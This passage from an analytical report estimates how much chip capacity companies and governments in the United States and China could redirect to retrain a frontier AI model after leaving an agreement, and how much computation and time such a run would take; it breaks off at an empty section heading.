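A developer that rents its chips can usually reassign them without breaking a contract, by switching its rented machines from serving to training. SemiAnalysis describes five-year rental contracts as typical, so the developer would also keep the chips long enough to do this. However, someone else owns the building and could cut off access. Microsoft or Oracle could do this to OpenAI, for example, if they opposed its departure from an agreement or if their government ordered them to stop it.

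A developer does not control all the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI estimates that this used about 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. It notes that a developer may be unable to move that computing power to research. The estimate for OpenAI probably already excludes the chips that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models.

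Contracts are a much larger obstacle for a cloud provider. At the end of 2025, about 1.1 million H100e of Google's working chips served outside customers, including Anthropic, and Google would have to break its agreements to take those chips back. Oracle has no frontier developer of its own, so it would face this problem with nearly all of its chips.

Contracts can also move computing power between developers quickly. SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic in May 2026 and agreed to rent 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e, to Google from October. An estimate of one company's share can therefore be out of date within months.

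### Lost revenue

Chips are scarce, so taking them from customers is expensive. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says that chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing in 2026 and that demand exceeds many manufacturers' forecasts.

Rental prices give a minimum cost. In August 2025, three-year contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Using a million H100e for 60 days would therefore cost $2.2 billion at $1.50 an hour and $6.5 billion at Google's price.

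A developer that moved its chips from serving customers to training would lose much more than their rental price. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If less than a third of that spending still went to serving customers, each dollar of it brought in more than $5 of revenue. With total computing costs of nearly $10 billion, quarterly revenue would be about $17 billion. If Anthropic moved every chip to training, it would lose all of that revenue and increase its research computing by only about half.

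This calculation probably overstates the cost under an agreement. Once research chips had moved to serving customers, inference would be more plentiful and cheaper, and the last chips added would earn the least. A company could take those back first, so the first million H100e it reassigned would cost much less than the last million.

### Legal powers

A state needs a legal basis to direct chips it does not own. In the United States, this would most likely be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and order companies to put national defence contracts ahead of their other work. The Act protects companies from claims for damages if obeying such an order makes them break another contract. This would remove much of the difficulty that existing contracts pose for cloud providers.

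These powers expire unless Congress renews them, as it has done many times, and the president has to connect the order to national defence. Taking over the data centres outright would be harder. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property. Companies could challenge an order that took most of their computing power for months, although those hoping to train the model themselves might welcome the order.

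China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation. The government may not need this power, because it owns the large telecoms companies, which run many data centres, and has plenty of informal influence over private companies. China could probably direct a larger fraction of its chips than the United States could, and do so faster, but this is a political judgment that data on chips can't settle.

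### Chips held abroad

American companies own many chips outside the United States. Engineers can run a training job from another country, so the US government could reassign these chips by giving orders to their owners. But the host country controls the building and the power supply. If it was a party to the agreement, it could shut the site down or seize the chips. The US government could therefore rely less on chips abroad than on chips at home.

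The same applies to Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, with the added problem that the chips' owner may be American. Beijing could not count on keeping access to those chips after leaving an agreement.

### One company or cloud provider

OpenAI used about 11% of the world's working computing power at the end of 2025 (1.74 of 16 million H100e). If it reassigned only as much as it then used for research, s would be about 5%. If it reassigned everything except a tenth kept for spare machines, repairs and its most important customers, s would be about 10%. The 5% estimate is based on OpenAI's reported spending, and the 10% estimate on a guess about how much business it would give up.

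Google could reassign DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e without taking capacity from outside customers, which makes s about 10%, although some of those chips serve Gemini's users. Adding all its other internal systems, such as advertising, would bring s to about 14%. Also breaking its cloud contracts would raise s to 21%, but a company acting alone would be unlikely to do that. Uncertainty about DeepMind's chips alone means the 10% could be anywhere from 6% to 16%.

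### The United States

Suppose the US government left an agreement at the end of 2026 and directed companies to rebuild a model together. If N is 35 million H100e, the middle of the estimated range, a 72% share would put about 25 million H100e in the US.

The five large developers used 38% of the world's working stock at the end of 2025. If about a tenth of their chips are abroad, those in the United States make up about 35% of the world's stock, which leaves 37% for all other users in the country. The government could take more from the developers, whose engineers already know how to train such models, than from banks, hospitals and small cloud customers.

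| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the five developers | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Taken from other users in the country | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Reassignable share (s) of the world's stock | 18% | 37% | 54% |
| Computing power (million H100e) | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The 72% and 38% come from Epoch AI's data. The tenth held abroad and the percentages in the first two rows are judgments. The low case is slightly below what the developers used for research at the end of 2025, so it would require few sacrifices relative to then. The high case resembles a wartime mobilisation, and most commercial AI services would stop.

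In the central case, 60 days of computing would cost between $28 billion and $84 billion at the two rental prices above. AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, so the government could afford to compensate the owners. Losing services that businesses use every day would probably deter the government more than the cost.

The estimate rises as the developers' share grows. If the five developers used half of the world's stock by the end of 2026, with little of it abroad, s would be about 44% in the central case.

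### China

China's 10% share of the world's computing power would be 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2026, assuming its share of the working stock equals its share of chips acquired since 2022.

How much of this stock a single effort could use is again a judgment. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China has 15% of the world's computing power and brings two-thirds of it, or 10% of the world's total, together in one national project. Applying the same fraction to Epoch AI's lower figure gives s of about 7%, or 2.3 million H100e. The two-thirds is an assumption of the scenario, and nobody has observed China concentrating its chips to that degree.

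China's chips are probably more scattered than American ones. Liang reports that only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres, including some under construction, are in China. If the government could use only a quarter of the country's chips, s would be 2.5%, or 0.9 million H100e. If smuggled and uncounted chips brought China's share to 12% and the government used nine-tenths of them, s would be 11%, or 3.8 million.

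In the central cases, the United States could reassign nearly six times as much computing power as China, and Google alone could reassign more than China. But government direction would make a larger proportional difference in China. *Why America Wins* puts the Chinese developer DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's computing power, so a Chinese national effort would have about seven times as much as DeepSeek. An American national effort would have between three and four times as much as OpenAI. Alibaba and other large Chinese companies have more chips than DeepSeek, so using them for the comparison would bring China's multiple closer to the American one.

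## How much computation a frontier model requires

A developer that already knows how to build one of the leading models of late 2026 probably needs between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train it from scratch. This training requirement (C) is hard to estimate because developers usually keep the figure secret. Working out how to build the model takes far more computation, perhaps 10^28 FLOP in a year at a single company. A developer that kept the weights of an earlier version might need only about 10^25 FLOP.

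### Estimating training compute from outside

The usual estimate for pretraining, the first stage of training, is 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per weight, plus about four more operations per weight to work out how to adjust it. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their weights, so only those weights count in the estimate.

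Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Those figures imply 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training computation.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours to train the same model. Meta trained it in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilization, this gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth more than the first method.

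When a company publishes none of these numbers, outsiders have to guess them, and the errors multiply. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the size of AI models, cut an estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The earlier estimate assumed 650 billion active parameters, a size that fitted Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins, and 120 tokens of text per parameter. After Anthropic said that most of its recent models had used much less computation, Nesov lowered these guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter.

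The new model is only 31% smaller, but the total computation is four times lower. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a smaller model is also trained on less text, so an error in its size affects the total through both the parameter count and the amount of text. The same prices fit both guesses because Nesov now assumes that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently when they serve customers.

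### Why reinforcement learning is harder to count

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If it discards three attempts out of four, the total rises to 14 for each token it trains on, because it still had to generate the discarded attempts. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a developer made or kept.

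Estimating computation from the number of chips and how long they ran is also less reliable here. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so their utilization is lower than in pretraining. Some chips may also be running the models that grade the attempts.

The amount of computation used after pretraining varies widely between models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 in early 2025, around 5% of what V3 itself had taken. When xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched Grok 4 that July, its chart showed reinforcement learning using about as much computation as pretraining. An estimate based only on the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining text would therefore miss about 5% of the total for R1 but about half for Grok 4.

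It is also unclear which computation to count toward a given model. Developers often train a model partly on text that another model wrote, or teach it to imitate a larger one. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 might have learned from the larger Mythos 5 in this way. If an agreement required the deletion of both models, a party might have to rebuild the larger one before it could rebuild the smaller one. In that case, C would have to include the computation for both.

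### Grok 4 and Anthropic's disclosure

Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If the largest runs had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, they would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The chips OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025, about 0.9 million H100e, could complete a run of that size in under three months at 40% utilization.

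Anthropic's figures are far lower. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same on social media and added that outsiders usually overestimate the computation behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

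McCandlish's statement covers most of the models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", so the low figures don't apply only to small, cheap models. Any exceptions are most likely to be the largest models. Anthropic's releases in 2026 included Mythos Preview, three versions of Fable 5, and the smaller Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Nesov believes that Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If he is right, the models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 were earlier versions of Opus.

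The statement does not cover unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes. The strongest, from November, scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scored 179.4.

According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and everything else after pretraining. Otherwise, the true total could have been twice as high. The figure is for individual training runs, so it leaves out the experiments that came before them. It may also leave out some of the computation used to produce synthetic data (training text written by models). Kaplan lists both experiments and synthetic data among the reasons a developer still needs enormous computing power.

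The two anchors are compatible. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers have since learned to get more from each FLOP. The anchors also come from different companies, and McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although Anthropic cannot see their data. If Anthropic is more efficient, 10^26 FLOP is too low for a party that has to rely on another company's methods.

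Anthropic seems unlikely to have published an outright falsehood. It did have a reason to publish a low number, because it has argued since June that regulation should apply to runs above 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. But the lower threshold would bring more of its own models under regulation, and McCandlish acknowledges that the disclosure helps competitors.

### The largest models of 2026

There is no good estimate of how much computation the largest models of 2026 required. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement but not supported by it. He also guesses that Anthropic's next model, which is larger, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic has postponed that model's pretraining by at least six weeks, and Nesov expects it to begin in January 2027.

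If these guesses are right, training the largest Claude model on the market took somewhat less computation than training Grok 4 did a year earlier. Its successor would take three times as much as Grok 4, still well below the 5 × 10^27 that the old trend implies. OpenAI and Google may have trained larger models without announcing their size.

For a model at the level of Anthropic's best public ones, a reasonable central range is 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, well below the 10^27 in the first worked example. At 10^26 FLOP, the main computation in that example would take about six days instead of 58, so the serial limit would determine the length of the run.

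C also depends on what the developer wants the model for. For a given amount of training computation, there is a best balance between model size and the amount of text. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that companies depart from this balance by up to a factor of 100, using smaller models and more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A state without millions of customers could get the same capability with somewhat less pretraining computation by training a larger model on less text. It would lose part of the saving in reinforcement learning, where every attempt would have to run on the larger model.

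### The experiments behind a final run

The final training run uses a small part of a frontier developer's computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and development. Probably less than $1 billion of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, test runs and unreleased models. At $2 an hour, $5 billion buys 2.5 billion hours of H100 time, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

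Anthropic appears to have a similar imbalance. At the end of 2025 it had roughly 0.7 million H100e for research, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days at 40% utilization. Over a year, the same chips could perform 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, or 9 × 10^27 if experiments reach only half that utilization. Even training ten models at 10^26 FLOP each would use at most about a ninth of the total.

How much of this work a party would have to repeat depends on what it still knows. Most experiments test ideas that fail, and a developer that still has its records and staff would not need to test them again. It would need some trial runs to check that its code still works on the reassigned chips, but these can be small.

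A party that never had the methods is in a very different position. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes researchers and experiment computing as inputs that are each useful only with the other. It uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same researchers and a quarter of the computing power, a party would progress a little more than half as fast (0.25^0.45 ≈ 0.54). The exponents are a modelling choice, but they illustrate why a shortage of chips slows research less than proportionally.

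A party rebuilding a frontier model could skip some of the experiments, because it would know that the model is possible and could read whatever other developers had published. So 10^28 FLOP is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

### Starting from kept weights

A party that kept the weights from the end of pretraining has to repeat only reinforcement learning, which took about 5% as much computation as pretraining for R1 and about 100% as much for Grok 4. At those ratios, if a model took 10^26 FLOP for both stages combined, repeating reinforcement learning would take between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

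The gains from this stage can be very large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same pretraining loss (0.904), and o3's is almost identical (0.902), but 机器之心 reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss (0.876) but scored only 137. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* describes the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. It cautions that the scores come from tests with different settings, but this would hardly explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

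A party that has kept a model's weights can also continue pretraining from them. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by training Fable 5 for longer. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 between the two, a substantial improvement by the standards of its earlier models. The amount of computation this took is unknown, but it would have been less than starting again, because Anthropic had already done the first part of the run.

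| What the party has to do | Central value of C (FLOP) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training from kept weights | 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Repeat the final run with known methods | 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 |
| Repeat the final run and most of the research | 10^28 | 3 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 |

The ranges in the table are judgments based on the examples above. The highest central value is a thousand times the lowest, so what a party kept matters far more than whether the final run took 10^26 or 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

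### How quickly the requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, a trend called algorithmic progress. It includes better model designs, training methods and data.

It is difficult to measure how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls over several years, because tests become too easy and researchers replace them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a common scale, with values chosen to reproduce the known scores. Models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. The study estimates that the computation newer models needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year.

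Estimates of this rate vary widely. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models up to 2023, found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

Either rate lowers C substantially. Reaching Grok 4's level took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. Seventeen months later, it would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP at the sixfold rate or 1.2 × 10^26 at the 2.8-fold rate. Several of Anthropic's 2026 models are more capable than Grok 4 and used less than 10^26 FLOP, which fits the faster rate better. But this is weak evidence, because Anthropic may already have been more efficient than xAI in 2025.

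Patel and Han measured the sources of progress directly, at a very small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7.

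The two gains were mostly independent, so they combine to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, much slower than the sixfold estimate. The experiment covered only pretraining and public methods, so it left out reinforcement learning and any methods companies keep secret. It was also about ten million times smaller than a frontier run, and Patel and Han think that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

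If data accounts for much of the progress, a party that deleted its weights but kept its training data would keep much of its efficiency, while one working only from published descriptions of the methods would have to collect and filter the data again.

### What OpenAI's loss data adds

Progress may have accelerated in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between 4 and 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*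 (2026).

This is a change in loss, and it does not translate directly into a change in C, because the curve looks the same whether a developer found better methods or used more computation. Better methods would lower C for any given model, while larger runs would mean that OpenAI's newest models take more computation to rebuild than its older ones.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that both happened, and that neither was a lasting acceleration. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it completed around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements and then used spare computing power for larger runs. This explanation fits the timing well, since the break in the trend comes almost exactly when that model appeared.

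The break could also be partly a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledged using only a small amount of test data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the published figures may not correct for this. But Mowshowitz doubts that measurement explains the shape of the curve.

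Two further comparisons suggest caution. METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own capability index. One explanation it offers is that models differ in how well they use long answers, which affects test scores but not pretraining loss. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR says part of the difference may come from OpenAI's unusually flat curve before 2026. The two companies' loss values are not directly comparable because they use different test data.

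Nesov guesses that the new pretraining methods of 2026 reduce the computation needed about threefold. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP without them, its owner could now rebuild it with 10^26 FLOP. This saving is substantial but within the sixfold annual trend. There is no strong reason to use a faster rate until a developer publishes the computation behind each point on its loss curve.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

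Some algorithmic improvements save a larger share of computation in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, supposing that a mixture of experts reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Companies have made their runs larger every year, so part of the efficiency gain they measure comes from the larger scale.

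Davidson explains how a company could separate the efficiency gain at a fixed scale from the extra gain that comes with training at a larger scale. Suppose the company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. The company could also apply the new methods to a run of only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale.

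Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their runs do not grow much in that time. Over longer periods, the difference could be large. Patel and Han argue that better model designs have been valuable mainly because they make large runs possible, by preventing the failures that occur as models and clusters grow. An experiment with 10^19 FLOP would miss most of that value, which may be one reason the measured progress was so slow.

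The benefit of these methods depends mainly on the size of the run, and a party rebuilding with fewer chips than the original developer can do the same run over a longer time, so the objection does not count against it. At 40% utilization, a million H100e perform 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours, and 100,000 perform it in about 15 days. Even the low estimate for a Chinese national effort, 0.9 million H100e, is far more than a party needs to do the same run, and this remains true if C is several times higher.

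A party with 10,000 H100e would need nearly five months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so it might settle for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 15 days. The smaller run would produce a weaker model, and the newest methods would help the party less than they helped the original developer. The sixfold annual rate would also be too optimistic for this party, because it comes from a period in which the largest runs kept growing.

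## How fast reassigned chips can train a model

In large training runs, chips do useful arithmetic at roughly a fifth of their 8-bit peak speed, which is the speed that defines an H100-equivalent. A reasonable value for utilization (u) is therefore 20%, half the figure in the examples so far. The chips also have to work together, which limits how many can help. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP, extra chips probably start to become less useful in pretraining at around 450,000 H100e.

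### Peak speeds and number formats

Chips calculate faster with numbers that have fewer bits. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes training Turkish legal models on H100s, gives the chip's 16-bit peak as 989 trillion operations a second, about half the 8-bit peak (P) in the formula. Nvidia also advertises double these speeds for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, but developers rarely train with such matrices.

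Many developers still train mostly in 16-bit arithmetic because rounding errors in 8-bit arithmetic can make training unstable. With 250,000 H100e, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 5.8 days at 40% of the 8-bit peak but 11.6 days at 40% of the 16-bit peak. P in the formula is the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak, so a reported utilization of 40% for a 16-bit run corresponds to u = 20%.

By convention, utilization is a run's speed divided by the 16-bit peak, even if the run used a faster format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that a run in 4-bit arithmetic can therefore exceed 100% utilization. A party that could train a frontier model mainly in 4-bit arithmetic would also train it faster than its H100e count suggests.

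### Utilization in published runs

Frontier developers rarely publish their utilization, so the evidence comes from other companies and from speed tests. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 imply about 340 trillion operations a second per H100 over the whole training run. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) measured 368 trillion per chip when training DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit arithmetic on 1,024 H100s, and 1,233 trillion per chip on Nvidia's newer GB300. These tests divided the work evenly among the model's experts, whereas real text divides it unevenly.

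*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an internal Nvidia model with two trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300s. The test reached 1,060 trillion operations a second per chip without forcing the work to be spread evenly.

The best recent account of a complete run is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the American start-up Reflection, which pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300s in 21.9 days. The chips averaged 18% of their 16-bit peak during training steps. Beam's size and the amount of training text imply that the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which works out to an average of 13% of peak over the full 21.9 days, including interruptions.

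The table expresses each speed as u, its share of the 8-bit peak. For the GB300, it uses a peak of 4.5 × 10^15, twice the 16-bit figure that Reflection gives.

| Run | Published | Chips | Trillion operations per chip per second | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, whole job | 2024 | H100 | 340 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3, speed test | March 2026 | H100 | 368 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, speed test | March 2026 | GB300 | 1,233 | 27% |
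| Nvidia's internal model, speed test | November 2026 | GB300 | 1,060 | 24% |
| Beam, training steps only | November 2026 | GB300 | 405 | 9% |
| Beam, with interruptions | November 2026 | GB300 | 290 | 6% |

Beam is probably a poor guide to what a frontier developer would achieve. It was Reflection's first open-weight model, and it uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, so the chips do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. But the speed tests don't include the breakdowns that happen in a real run. A range of 10% to 30% covers most plausible cases. At 20%, a million H100e would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 70 hours, compared with 35 hours at 40%.

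### Where the rest of the speed goes

Part of the loss occurs inside each chip. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its main memory, but its arithmetic circuits can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one byte, and they sit idle if they have fewer to do. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that the matrices must be about 900 numbers wide to keep the circuits busy. Spreading a model over more chips gives each chip smaller pieces, so this problem gets worse as a cluster grows.

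A shortage of memory also slows training. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts on one chip sometimes receive far more tokens than usual. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports such spikes in about 2.9% of steps, with up to 2.6 times the average load. On 512 chips, settings that left little memory spare reached 30.0% of peak speed but crashed when a spike came, and each restart took as long as 16 normal steps. Safer settings avoided the crashes but reached only 24.6%. The team's system, which adjusts memory use from batch to batch, reached 35% on 12,288 chips.

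Breakdowns slowed Reflection more than memory did. Pretraining stopped and restarted 103 times. The chips typically resumed within ten minutes but took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed. Of the 21.9 days, 77% went to steps that counted towards the final model. Reflection used the cluster for something else for 1.7 of the lost days. After the engineers fixed the most common problems, the share rose to 92% for the last 3.4 days. A party in a hurry might finish its main run before finding all such problems.

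### Spreading one model over many chips

Training needs far more memory than a single chip has. For each parameter, the chips usually store the weight, its gradient (how the weight should change) and several running averages, which together take about 16 bytes. That comes to 8 terabytes for Beam, while a GB300 has 0.3 terabytes. Developers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work among chips.

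One way to divide training among chips is to split the data. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text, and the groups average their gradients at the end of each step. To do this, each group receives about two numbers per parameter, which is 4 terabytes per step for a trillion parameters in 16-bit numbers. If a group has 64 chips and each can receive 50 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 1.25 seconds. The chips can send the first gradients while they calculate the rest, so if a step takes several seconds, most of the exchange overlaps with the calculation.

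Developers can also split the model by layers, so that each group of chips processes a few layers and passes the results on. This needs little communication, but the last group is idle until the first results reach it. With eight groups and a batch cut into eight pieces, the chips are idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 56 pieces reduces this to 11%, but chips process smaller pieces less efficiently. Newer schedules avoid nearly all of this idle time by postponing some calculations to fill it.

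Splitting individual matrices across chips requires the fastest links. Each chip multiplies part of a matrix, and the chips have to combine their results in every layer before any of them can continue. GB300s come in racks of 72, in which each chip can receive 900 gigabytes a second from the others. Between racks, each chip could receive 100 gigabytes a second in Nvidia's test cluster and 50 in Reflection's. Reflection therefore split matrices only among chips in the same rack. It also kept the experts split within a rack, because each token's data has to be sent to its experts and back in every layer that has them.

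Fan and colleagues reduce the waiting by storing slices of the weights on many chips and fetching each slice shortly before it is needed. The order in which the weights are used is known in advance, so the chips can fetch them while doing other work. On a cut-down version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this was 27 to 31% faster than a well-tuned combination of the older methods.

### Which inference chips can train

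A modern inference fleet may need no new hardware to train a model. Reflection used the same type of rack for training and for most of its inference. During reinforcement learning, it changed the number of training chips several times, using five configurations, without losing the model's progress.

Older or cheaper fleets are less suitable for training. Reflection offers a 4-bit version of Beam that takes up about 0.29 terabytes, so a single server with eight H100s (0.64 terabytes of memory) can run it. Training Beam would take at least 13 such servers with fast links between them. A company that bought its servers so that each could answer questions on its own may have saved money by connecting them with an ordinary network, which would make them almost useless for pretraining Beam.

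Mixing chip generations can also slow training, because all the chips must finish a step before the next one begins. If a GB300 and an H100 get equal shares of the work, the GB300 sits idle for more than half the time. Engineers can give the slower chips less to do, but leaving them out is often simpler. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia combines two generations of its Ascend chips. Chips from different makers are even harder to combine, because they use different software and links.

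The chip's maker matters less. Google trains its models on its own TPUs, and *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports about 90% scaling efficiency when going from 384 to 12,288 Intel processors. In the largest test by Zhai and colleagues, the chips averaged 164 trillion operations a second each. At 35% utilization, this implies a peak about half that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Even fairly weak chips can therefore train a trillion-parameter model efficiently if the links between them are good.

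About three-fifths of the computing power sold by mid-2026 was less than a year old, which limits the problem of aging chips. But even a new cluster needs spare chips. Reflection assigned 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to its main job and kept the other eight (11%) for repairs and less important work. It seems reasonable to leave 10 to 30% of the reassigned chips out of pretraining, though this range is a judgment. Most of the chips left out could still help with reinforcement learning.

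### The serial limit in pretraining

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and use the results to update the model's weights. Adding chips can shorten a step because each chip processes less of the batch, but the next step cannot start until the weights are updated. The shortest possible training time is therefore the number of steps multiplied by the shortest possible time per step.

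Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. A batch gives a noisy estimate of the best change to the weights, and once the estimate is good, more text hardly improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation for the progress made in one step:

**progress = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)**

A batch of the critical size achieves half the maximum progress per step. A batch twice that size achieves two-thirds, so the developer does twice the computation for a third more progress. The critical size grows as models improve, but nobody is sure how quickly. If training computation rises a hundredfold, the critical size roughly doubles under the cautious assumption that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prefer, and grows almost fivefold under a trend reported by DeepSeek.

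A training step also has a minimum duration. In a model with 100 blocks of layers, the chips must do two matrix multiplications per block in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, however small the matrices are. The 400 multiplications therefore take at least 3.6 milliseconds.

Take a model with 450 billion active parameters trained on 27 trillion tokens, which is Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models.

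| Tokens per batch | Steps | Total time at 3.6 milliseconds per step | Total time at 1 second per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 6.75 million | 6.8 hours | 78 days |
| 40 million | 675,000 | 41 minutes | 7.8 days |
| 100 million | 270,000 | 16 minutes | 3.1 days |

Steps of 3.6 milliseconds would take an impractically large number of chips. One second is a more realistic minimum, since averaging the gradients took slightly longer than that in the example above. Fan and colleagues' steps took about six seconds, with batches of 100 million tokens, but they measured speed and did not test whether a model learns well from such large batches. They tested learning on a much smaller model, with batches of about 6 million tokens.

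### When extra chips stop paying off

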